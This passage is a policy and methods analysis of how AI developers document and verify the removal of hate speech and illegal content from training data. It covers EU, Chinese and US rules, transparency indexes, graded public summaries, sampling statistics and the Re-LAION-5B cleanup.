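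According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and expected companies to have their documentation ready. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not relax the documentation duties in Article 53. The European Commission marks the amended passages in its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and none are in that article.

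These penalties apply to a missing or inadequate summary, not to the presence of hate speech in the training data. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission says it will not check whether particular content went into training. Nobody would routinely compare a provider's description of its hate-speech filter with the text the filter left in.

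### The gap between illegal and toxic

The main EU law on hate speech is Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA. It requires member states to criminalize public incitement to violence or hatred against a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, color, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. They must also criminalize publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivializing genocide and certain other crimes, if this is likely to incite violence or hatred against such a group or one of its members. Member states may choose to punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or is threatening, abusive or insulting.

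This standard covers a small part of what toxicity filters look for. None of the five example sentences in the section on definitions would meet it, although IBM's definitions cover all five. Two of them, the insult to a woman in an argument and the joke about showing a female boss the kitchen, concern a person's sex, which is not on the list. Even the comments about Muslims on the mosque page might be lawful, because demeaning a religious group is not always incitement to hatred.

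EU law will soon cover more hatred of women. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize online incitement to violence or hatred based on gender. But most sexist insults and jokes would not amount to incitement.

National laws often go further than EU law. France's press law also covers sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and disability, and it punishes public insults on these grounds as well as incitement. Germany's incitement law protects "sections of the population" as well as national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and a Cologne appeal court ruled in 2020 that this can include women. Germany also criminalizes ordinary personal insults, so "you stupid bitch" could be an offense there without being hate speech under EU law.

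The template doesn't specify whether text that is illegal only in some member states counts as "illegal content under Union law". A provider could read the phrase narrowly and not report how it handled homophobic incitement, even though that is a crime in several EU countries. On either reading, section 3.2 leaves out a lot of abusive but lawful text, such as racist stereotypes, bullying, mockery of disabled people and most slurs.

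A filter also can't easily identify illegal text, because these laws punish what a person does with the words. A speech that incites hatred may be a crime at a rally but not when a historian quotes it. Copying it into a private dataset is not public incitement either. The European Commission's reason for removing illegal material is instead that a model might reproduce and spread it at scale. Lawful abuse carries the same risk, so this reasoning would support a broader question about toxic text.

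### China's numerical limits

China's approach began with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003, from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, GB/T 45654, under the same title in 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

Both set limits on "illegal and unhealthy information". Before collecting data from a source, a provider must test a random sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It repeats the test after collection and then filters all the data. The 2025 standard recommends these checks:

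| Check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% harmful |
| Human check of filtered data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Software check of filtered data | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The 4,000-item and 10% checks were requirements in the 2024 document, but in the 2025 version they are in an appendix marked "for reference". The same sample sizes and pass rates are in the main text of a companion standard that took effect on the same day, the Standardization Administration of China's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025).

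The companion standard also comes closest to requiring a record of removal. Providers must record how they dealt with the content they filtered, and assessors check that the records give the name of the data, the filtering method, the result and what the provider did about it. They also check at least 1,000 items from the processed data for harmful content. If they find any, the provider must have recorded it and kept it out of training.

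Providers must promptly delete intermediate or temporary data produced while filtering fine-tuning data. If that includes the rejected items, an auditor could not read them to count the false positives. Researchers can do this with the Portuguese dataset whose makers published the items they removed.

GB/T marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but companies have a strong reason to comply. According to SESEC, a project that tracks Chinese standards for European organizations, the 2024 document sets the standard for the security assessment in China's interim rules on generative AI. Under TC260's instructions, companies submit an assessment report when they register a service with the authorities. If they carry out the assessment themselves, the legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal review must sign the report. A company that uses a different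 measure must prove that it is equally effective. These rules do not require companies to publish their results.

It is unclear how strictly the authorities apply the limits. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the 2025 standard and questioned how enforceable its stricter measures are, because competition among Chinese AI companies is fierce. Some of those companies, including DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, helped draft the standard.

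### What the Chinese pass rates measure

The data limits cover 29 risks. These include promoting ethnic hatred and discriminating by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health, so the standards cover much more hateful content than the EU's Framework Decision. But the risks also include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, infringing copyright and invading privacy. CSET notes in its introduction to a draft of the companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

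A single pass rate for all 29 risks is a poor measure of hate speech. A dataset could fail because it contains political criticism, or pass despite a good deal of racist abuse because it contains little else on the list. Assessors would need to report each risk separately to distinguish these cases.

The limits are also loose compared with the amount of hate speech researchers find. The human check allows 160 harmful items in 4,000. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 0.2% of Common Crawl pages promote hate or violence, or about eight pages in 4,000. A developer could therefore skip hate-speech filtering and still pass if the sample had few other problems.

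The 5% limit for each source should catch a forum devoted to racist abuse if the provider tests the forum separately. But a "source" can be a website, a data supplier or a whole open-source dataset. If the provider tests a dataset containing the forum as a single source, millions of harmless pages can keep the abusive share below 5%.

The software check has another weakness, because the standard does not require the provider to test the data with a different tool from the one that filtered it. A classifier will find almost nothing above its own threshold in data it has just filtered, however much it missed the first time. The word-based audit of C4 had the same problem, because the dataset had already been filtered with a word list.

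The human check avoids this problem if the readers know what to look for. A sample of 4,000 is also fairly precise. If 4% of the pages are harmful, random samples of that size will usually give a figure between 3.4% and 4.6%. But if only 0.2% are hate speech, a sample will usually contain between 3 and 14 hateful pages, which is too wide a range to compare two good filters.

### California and US federal guidance

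California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The summary must state the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information.

They must also state whether they did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the datasets, and why. A developer that removed hate speech might mention it here, but the law doesn't require developers to disclose anything about toxic, hateful or even illegal content, or to describe the filter or its results. "We cleaned the data to improve quality and safety" would arguably be enough.

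The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" as one of 12 risks in AI 600-1, its 2024 guide to managing the risks of generative AI. Among its many suggested actions, the guide recommends assessing whether training data contains harmful bias, obscenity, extremism or violence, and how much. Such an assessment would be closer to an audit than anything in the EU template. But the guide is voluntary, sets no pass rate or sample size, and does not require companies to report what they find.

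### General descriptions or numerical tests

The European Commission defends general descriptions mainly as a way to protect trade secrets, such as companies' exact methods of curating data. The Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". Curation methods have commercial value because a filter's threshold can affect a model's general ability, as Dolma's developers found. In December 2025, xAI sued to block California's law, arguing in part that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

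Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish a complete filtering method, but a weak reason to withhold every result. Meta, for example, published an estimate of the hate speech in Llama 2's training data without revealing which websites it had used. Trade secrets are an even weaker reason to leave numbers out of the Model Documentation Form, because the authorities that receive it must keep it confidential.

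The Commission also wants to spare small providers unnecessary work. Reading 4,000 short documents at a minute each takes about 67 hours, which is little work for a company that can afford pretraining. It would be harder for a small team working in a dozen languages if each language needed its own sample. But a company that modifies an existing model has to summarize only the data it added, and a requirement to check samples could likewise cover only that data.

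The current template also serves some of its intended readers poorly. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, argued that individuals and groups may need information about training data for many legitimate reasons. The Commission accepts that the summary should help researchers assess potential harms and help companies prevent discrimination when they build on a model, but a statement that the provider used keywords and classifiers is of little use to either group.

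A developer can at least fail a numerical test, and an inspector can repeat it. The test also forces the developer to look at the data after filtering. The usual objection, which earlier audits support, is that the result depends on the definition and the detector. Publishing the definition and having people read a random sample would reduce that problem, but wouldn't stop a government from choosing a definition that includes criticism of the government.

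Pass rates also give developers an incentive to remove too much. The Chinese tests of training data count harmful items that remain, but not harmless ones that the filter deleted. A developer could pass more easily by discarding every page that mentions gay people or Muslims. Under the 2025 standard, finished models should refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, but there is no similar limit on how much harmless text a filter can delete.

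## What developers disclose about their filtering

Before the EU began to require public summaries, developers described their filters mainly in technical reports, the papers that accompany a model's release. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters and surveyed 55 of these reports to find out what developers wrote about removing harmful text. Many developers wrote little or nothing, and the public summaries for two of the leading commercial models add little.

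### Technical reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier selected models from six public leaderboards. They took every system above the baseline on SuperGLUE and the top 50 on SQuAD, two older tests of language understanding. From newer rankings, they took the top 50 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and every model that scored at least 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also included all the models on two safety leaderboards. This gave them 47 reports, which they searched for words such as "filter", "toxic", "hate" and "stereotype". They found 13 more papers through these reports, for a total of 60, but they give a final count of 55 without explaining the difference.

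They sorted the descriptions into eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the developers did | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Used only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Picked web pages by a simple rule, such as votes on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality filter | Dropped pages that did not resemble a set of good ones | Gopher, GLaM |
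| Toxicity classifier | Removed text that a trained program rated as harmful | Qwen, Dolma |
| Rules | Removed text that contained listed words or broke other simple rules | C4, Gemma |
| Address blocklist | Removed pages from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Had people choose websites or label examples | ROOTS, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Applied the developer's own policy on harmful content | Gemini, Llama 3 |

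Of the strategies in the table, only classifiers, rules and blocklists find and remove harmful text. The first three strategies select text by source or quality, which does little against hate. "Safety policy" hardly describes a method. Gemini's developers wrote that they removed harmful content "based on our policies", which leaves open what they counted as harmful and how they found it. Llama 3 is in the same category, but according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, its developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage, so a model's place in the table doesn't mean that its developers removed anything.

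The paper's full table covers 37 models and datasets. The reports for 10 of them mentioned no strategy: Alpaca, Claude, GPT-4, Zephyr, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova and Reka. Alpaca and Zephyr are fine-tuned versions of other organizations' models, so their makers had no pretraining data of their own to filter. The other eight include some of the most widely used models of their time.

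Developers whose reports don't mention filtering may still have filtered their data. For example, OpenAI paid for the labels that Time reported on before it released GPT-4, partly to help remove hateful text from training data. Leaving filtering out of a report is a choice about what to publish, and it is only weak evidence that the company didn't filter.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe a change over time. The developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful content. After critics drew attention to it around 2021, some developers built specific filters and released their methods and results. More recent reports often follow the standard documentation templates but fill them with generic descriptions. The report for Gemma, an open model from Google, covers the subject in a few lines. It describes using "heuristics and model-based classifiers" to remove harmful or low-quality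 content, which could describe nearly every pipeline in this field, from a swearword list to a carefully tested transformer. The makers of Dolma, RedPajama and RefinedWeb released far more detail.

Stranisci and Hardmeier think developers have lost interest in filtering pretraining data and now rely on post-training to reduce harm. They may be right, but the survey can't show whether developers filter less or filter as much as before and write less about it. Competition and lawsuits over training data give companies reasons to disclose less.

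### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each piece of information that a company discloses in enough detail. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build on.

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, one of which was "Harmful data filtration". It asked whether a company that filters out harmful content describes the filter. A company could also earn the point by reporting that it did no such filtering, so the indicator rewarded openness whether or not anyone removed anything. IBM earned it in 2024 for describing its filter for hate, abuse and profanity, according to its entry in that edition, Stanford CRFM's *IBM*. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

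*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) merged some of the old indicators on data into broader ones. Three now cover data processing: which methods a company uses, the purpose of each, and how the company carries it out. None of the three is specifically about harmful content, so a company could earn all three points without mentioning toxic text. The index's model answer for the first lists six steps, including removal of duplicates and of child sexual abuse images, but no filter for hate speech.

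IBM earned all three, and its answers in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* are unusually detailed. The company listed eight processing steps, including a blocklist of addresses known to share pirated or harmful content and a set of HAP classifiers that "annotate and filter out flagged data". It also named the open-source software it used.

Even so, IBM did not give a threshold for the HAP classifiers or say how much they removed. It did give thresholds for page layout. Its quality filter removes documents in which more than 90% of lines are bullet points, for example, or more than 30% end in an ellipsis. IBM has also published a recipe for recreating its filtered version of Common Crawl, which may supply some of the missing detail.

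Two other statements by IBM are more useful for checking its claims. It reported that Schellman, an outside auditor, had direct access to the training data while certifying the company under ISO 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI. The certificate shows that a company can open its data to an outsider without publishing it, though it doesn't mean that anyone measured the hate speech. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the IBM researcher Petros Zerfos said, "We also keep a record of most of the data we ultimately discard." An auditor who could read that record could count how many of the discards were harmless.

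Google earned one of the three points, for explaining the purpose of its processing. In its answers about Gemini 2.5 in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google wrote that it filters pretraining data "for our strictest policies". It then listed six kinds of content that its models should not generate, including hate speech, harassment and unsound medical advice. The list is about output, and Google did not say which of the six policies are the strictest, so the filter could easily cover hate speech or could cover only child sexual abuse. The scorers withheld the point for methods because they could not tell whether Google had listed all its methods.

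Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on all 34 indicators about how companies build their models, including those on data processing. Anthropic also scored zero on data processing. It earned at most three of the 34 points, and according to its scores by topic, all of them were for how it acquires data.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average total score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Much of the fall comes from a change in which companies the index covers. Four companies new to the index scored well below the 2024 average, with 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49, a fall of only 5 or 6 points. The test also changed, with 55 new indicators and only 9 unchanged.

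Some companies did disclose less. Meta's score on the index fell 29 points and Mistral's fell 37. Meta had published an estimate of the hate speech in Llama 2's training data, but it released no technical report for Llama 4 in which such an estimate could appear. IBM's score rose 31 points to 95, the highest in the index's history.

The scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to write their own reports, and they tended to score higher. After seeing their first scores, companies corrected or added to their answers, which raised the average by nearly 10 points. A low score can mean that a company has something to hide or that it lacked time for the questionnaire, which is the reason one company gave for declining to take part.

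Companies that withhold details about training data usually cite trade secrets. Google gave another reason in its answers: detailed information about datasets could help attackers plant harmful material in them. This worry is reasonable for filters too, because someone who knew a filter's exact threshold could write text that scores just below it. But security and trade secrecy are both weak reasons to withhold results such as the share of documents removed.

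### What providers wrote about illegal content

Public summaries all follow one template, so they are easier to compare across companies than technical reports are. Section 3.2 of the template covers the removal of illegal content.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the removal of illegal content in two sentences. It states that OpenAI applies measures "intended to avoid or remove illegal content under Union law", which is nearly the template's wording, and that these "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. It works well for child abuse images that investigators have already catalogued but can't detect a newly written racist comment.

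Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers filtering in a single sentence, in which the company says it takes measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". "Scoring" suggests a classifier, but Anthropic does not say what the scores measure.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute wrote that it removes toxic documents with a classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa. It linked to Toxic Commons, the labeled passages used to train the classifier, and added that quality filters on most datasets further reduce problematic content.

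| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names hate speech | No | No | No, only "toxic documents" |
| Names a method | Four it may have used | Four general terms | A particular classifier and its training data |
| Gives a threshold | No | No | No |
| Gives an amount removed | No | No | No |
| Reports a test of the filter | No | No | No |

The template has no question about hate speech, so it would be unfair to treat the first row as evasion. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic used the optional section 3.3 to describe any filtering of lawful abuse. OpenAI wrote in several other places that it had filtered the data "for quality and safety", without explaining what safety covers.

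OpenAI disclosed more about how it filtered for piracy. It named an official US list of websites known for copyright infringement and wrote that it used the list as a signal when excluding sites. Anyone can look up that list and see roughly what OpenAI meant. The company gave nothing comparable for hateful sites, although naming a blocklist would be no harder.

The question is about illegal content, but the Swiss answer describes a toxicity classifier, which doesn't detect illegality. The classifier may remove a lawful war memoir and keep politely worded Holocaust denial, which is a crime in several EU countries. It was not built to find terrorist manuals or pirated novels. For someone interested in hate speech, however, this answer is more useful than one limited to illegal content, because it also covers lawful abuse.

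The answer also covers only text. For image datasets, the institute wrote that it removed duplicates and converted the files to suitable formats and sizes, neither of which filters out hateful or illegal pictures. The training images include a 12-million-image subset of LAION, chosen for how attractive the pictures are. The makers of these datasets may have screened them earlier, but section 3.2 of the summary doesn't describe any screening.

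### How far such statements can be checked

A published summary proves that a company made a claim by a certain date. This has some value because a regulator can later compare the claim with the company's internal records, and it has more value when the claim is definite. Anthropic's sentence would be false if the company had done no filtering, and so would OpenAI's first sentence. But OpenAI's list of four methods commits the company to very little, because "may include" would still be true if it had used only one of them.

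Outsiders can't tell from either answer whether the measures covered all the data or how much hateful text they missed. Both models were trained on Common Crawl data, so researchers can measure hate in the raw crawl, but they can't work out how much was left after filtering because they don't know what the companies removed.

Outsiders can learn more about the filtering for Apertus, because they can compare its summary with the technical report on the first version. In the summary, the institute listed large public datasets and wrote that it had filtered them for toxicity, among other things. The list includes DCLM-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and the institute noted that it had treated this set in the same way as for the first Apertus. But according to the technical report, the developers did not run their toxicity classifier on DCLM-Edu for that version, so the claim in the summary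 needs checking.

The two statements can't both be accurate. Loose wording probably explains the conflict, since the entry for DCLM-Edu mentions only the removal of personal information and of sites that had opted out. The code for the first version is public, so anyone can check which filters the developers applied to which dataset. The technical report also gives the 5% cutoff that is missing from the summary.

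Outsiders would be unlikely to notice a similar mistake in OpenAI's or Anthropic's summary. Apertus looks less consistent on this point partly because its developers published enough for others to find the mistake.

### Grades and missing summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains the method, which uses 242 metrics to produce two grades. "Transparency" reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. "Usefulness" reflects whether people can find, understand and so act on it, for example to enforce a copyright.

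Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries when they finished searching in January 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) now lists 80, and the lab has graded 64 of them. The grades run from A+ to F, and the only F is for the usefulness of Microsoft's Phi-4 summary. The table gives the grades for eight models or groups of models.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
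|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries got a B+ or better for usefulness. Most of those 11 came from small companies or public projects, such as Pleias, the French firm that hosts the Toxic Commons data. Adobe's was the only one from a large software company, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

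These grades are a poor guide to toxicity filtering. Only 17 of the 242 metrics concern data processing, and they cover copyright opt-outs as well as illegal content. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the detailed evaluation, gives the whole summary 56% for transparency but its data-processing section 90%, although that section has only one sentence on illegal content. The section scored 100% for clarity, consistency and correctness, and 58% for completeness.

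The 90% mostly reflects how well Anthropic filled in the form, including a fuller answer on copyright, rather than how well it explained its filters. The lab also can't have checked the filtering itself when it scored correctness, because Anthropic doesn't publish the data. The lab gave the section only 57% for usefulness and flagged serious problems with how well the intended readers could understand it.

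The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen are Google's, and others include OpenAI's Sora 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four are IBM Granite models, and the lab found no summary for any IBM model. Two are from Writer, an American company. IBM and Writer came first and second in the 2025 Transparency Index, which was based on a questionnaire that researchers sent to companies, but apparently neither has published the summaries that EU law requires.

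That comparison needs some caution. The lab calls its list preliminary and reports that finding the summaries was the hardest part because providers put them in different places, so it may have missed some. At least one summary may not be due yet. Writer had already chosen Palmyra X5 as its flagship for the index in May 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that old.

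The lab, citing a 7 August 2026 report by the news site Euractiv, says the EU's AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied. The report's headline, "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures", suggests that the companies and the regulator disagree about how much detail the law requires. If the office decides that one general sentence is too little for section 3.2, it could require more and fine providers that don't supply it, whereas the lab can only lower their grades.

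## What a record of removal must contain to count as evidence

To check a claim of removal, a reader needs enough detail to repeat the filtering or test its result. The table lists the nine fields this requires, filled in with an invented record for a billion web documents.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Attacks on people over a group characteristic, and abuse of individuals, but not news reports or quotations. Labeling guide attached |
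| Filter and version | Classifier version 2.1, with a saved copy, run after the language and quality filters |
| Threshold | 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Unit | Scores each sentence, and removes the whole document if any sentence exceeds the threshold |
| Amount removed | 15 million documents (1.5%), with figures for each source and language |
| Error rates | 80% recall and 1% of harmless documents flagged, with separate figures for dialects and targeted groups |
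| Residual rate | 4 toxic documents in a random 3,000 of those kept, or 0.13% (95% interval 0.04% to 0.34%) |
| Who checked | Two readers per document, who did not see its score. An outside auditor drew the sample |
| Kept on purpose | Court records, which the filter skips |

The record's definition of the removed content should include the labelers' instructions, because a classifier's name can mislead. Dolma's "hate" classifier, for example, detects toxicity in general. A version number helps only if someone can still run that version, and for a language model used as a filter, the prompt is part of the version. The order of the filters also affects how much each one removes, since a toxicity filter can't remove a page that a quality filter has already discarded.

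The unit matters because long documents give a sentence filter more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will remove about 4% of harmless 40-sentence pages.

An overall removal rate can hide large differences between languages. A developer could report a rate of 1.5% after removing 1.6% of English documents, which make up nine-tenths of the set, and 0.6% of the rest. The lower rate might mean that the other languages contain less abuse or that the filter works badly in them. Sources that were never filtered need an entry too. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, advise companies that fill in the EU's public summary to state when a field does not apply, keep old versions available, and put the information in the document itself instead of behind links.

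Developers should also record a decision not to filter, so that readers know about it and can disagree. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023), which describes training the open multilingual model BLOOM further on Chinese text, includes a data card that warns of offensive text. The card explains that the text was left in because filtering can introduce new biases against marginalized groups.

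### What existing templates cover

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a list of questions for dataset makers to answer by hand. The questions cover whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, how the makers cleaned it, whether they saved the raw data, and whether others can get the cleaning software. They don't cover the filter's threshold, its error rates or the amount of data removed. The paper also states that datasheets are not meant as "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains.

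A dataset's makers can answer these questions fully and still leave the removal impossible to check. The datasheet for *MINT-1T* (2024), a very large set of text and images, links to the detector used for sexual images but says the raw data is withheld because it may contain offensive content. *RedCaps* (2021), a set of captioned images from Reddit, discarded everything it had filtered out for harmful language.

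Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, cover the language varieties in a dataset and the backgrounds of its speakers and labelers. They help readers judge whose idea of toxicity the labels reflect, but they don't describe a filter's performance. Model cards are closer to what is needed because they have fields for a model's version, its decision threshold and its test results by group. Developers usually write model cards for the finished model, but one for the toxicity classifier would supply much of the missing information.

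Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) complain in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* that dataset documentation is mostly free prose, which programs can't easily process. They propose Croissant-RAI, which extends Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) has properties for preprocessing steps, labeling software, the number of labels per item, labelers' demographics, disagreement between labelers, biases and limitations. It has none for a filter's threshold, the amount removed or error rates. A developer can put those numbers in the free-text property for preprocessing, but a program could not reliably find and compare them there.

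Adding numeric properties would be worthwhile because the Croissant format is already widespread. The Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face alone, though they may not all use the responsible-AI extension. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference now requires the extension for dataset submissions to one of its tracks (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*).

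### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 documents drawn at random from a filtered training set and find nothing toxic. If a fraction p of the set is still toxic, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper confidence limit. A training set of a billion documents could still contain up to about a million toxic ones.

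The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Lowering it to 0.01% would take a sample of 30,000 documents in which reviewers found no toxic ones. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss a toxic document. If they recognize only four in five, the limit for the original sample rises to 0.125%.

The sample supports much weaker claims about parts of the data. A language that makes up 1% of the training set will supply about 30 of the 3,000 documents, and even if all 30 are harmless, the harmful share in that language could be nearly 10%. To make a claim about each language, a developer needs a separate sample for each. The same arithmetic applies to false positives. A filter that flags none of 300 harmless texts in a dialect could still flag 1% of such texts overall.

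Reviewers can find more of a filter's misses by reading extra documents that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results by how common those scores are. They still need to read some documents with the lowest scores, because coded hate is likely to score that low.

### Correcting a detector's count

A detector can process far more documents than people can read, but its count includes its mistakes. To correct for them, a developer needs the detector's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of harmless documents that it leaves unflagged. The flagged documents consist of the toxic ones it catches and the harmless ones it gets wrong:

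flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the invented record, the filter flags 1.5% of documents, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. The true rate of toxic documents is therefore 0.005 / 0.79, or about 0.6%. Of the 15 million documents removed, about 5 million were toxic and 10 million were harmless. The filter missed about 1.3 million toxic documents, or 0.13% of the documents it kept.

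This gives a cross-check, because a random sample of 3,000 kept documents should then contain about four toxic ones. If reviewers found none, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, the developer should suspect that the error rates or the review are wrong.

The corrected figure is very sensitive to specificity. If the developer had measured specificity on 1,000 harmless documents and found 10 false positives, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The true rate of toxic documents could then be anything from zero to 1.3%. With 10,000 harmless documents and 100 false positives, the range narrows to between 0.4% and 0.9%, before allowing for uncertainty about recall. A record should therefore give the size of the test set along with the error rates.

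If a developer reruns the same detector on the data it has just filtered, the detector flags nothing and the formula gives an impossible rate of −1.3%. A developer that uses a different detector has to measure that detector's errors on the filtered text, because the toxic documents that remain are likely to be the ones that are hard to detect.

### Re-LAION-5B

One of the most detailed public records of a removal concerns child sexual abuse material rather than hate speech. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to known or likely abuse images. LAION (2023) wrote in a statement the same day that it had developed and published its own "rigorous filters". 404 Media's *massive ai dataset back online* quotes a franker reply to a researcher who asked on Discord about illegal data: "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

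LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that it already had a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image, computed in 2023 to guard against tampering. It compared these with about 16 million hashes of images and links from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with 3,114 from Thiel. This let LAION remove 2,236 matching links without opening any of them.

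LAION names its partners and dates each comparison, so readers can check its figures. It lists 1,129 matches from the Canadian center, 18 from the Internet Watch Foundation and 1,714 from Thiel. These add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the total as 2,236. Some images were probably on more than one list, though LAION does not say how many.

LAION also used a classifier's estimate of how likely each image was to be unsafe. For the main version, it removed images that scored above 0.95 if their text also contained suspicious keywords, a total of 65 million pairs. For a stricter version, it used a threshold of 0.45 and removed 176 million. LAION writes that it chose 0.95 because that was the lowest score among the abuse images identified. But in its log, LAION mentions 92 samples from Thiel with lower scores.

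The totals leave a larger gap. Subtracting 176 million from the original 5.85 billion pairs leaves about 5.67 billion, but LAION reports 5.53 billion for the new dataset and doesn't explain the difference of 150 million or so. There may be a harmless reason, but a table of removals at each step would have shown it.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper limit on the links to abuse material. This limit covers only material that its partners knew about in July 2024, and only exact copies, because resizing an image changes this kind of hash. LAION also can't tell how many of the 2,236 links were dead, or how many of the 65 million other pairs were harmless. It had good reason not to open links to illegal images, but developers who remove hate speech can usually have people read a sample, so they should be able to report error rates and a residual rate.

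### Ways to verify a record

Thiel could test LAION's claim because the dataset was public. When the filtering code is public too, anyone can rerun it, read what it removed and look for what it missed. This is the strongest check on the data, but copyright and privacy law can prevent publication. Publishing a dataset also doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on it.

Examining the finished model can't prove that material was removed from its training data either. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, consider it extremely hard to verify a description of training data from the model alone. They cite research in which language models completed passages word for word even though those passages were not in their training data.

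Developers can instead give an auditor confidential access. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a given document is in the data, seeing a sample, and seeing everything. An auditor limited to the first could submit known hateful pages and count how many remain, but could not estimate the overall residual rate. Estimating that rate takes a large random sample, which the auditor has to draw because a developer could hand over clean documents. A court has allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data, but Shen and colleagues point out that a search for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations.

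Audits also need steady funding. Shen and colleagues note that random checks by the US Food and Drug Administration in 1994 found misstated vitamin A and C content on 48% of products. Regulators later gave up checking food labels this way.

An auditor must also know that the data they inspect is the data used for training. Cryptographic commitments can help. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a company can publish a short code that reveals nothing about a model but ties the company to it, so the company can't swap the model after an audit. A developer could commit to a filtered dataset in the same way, but would still have to show that it trained on that dataset and nothing else.

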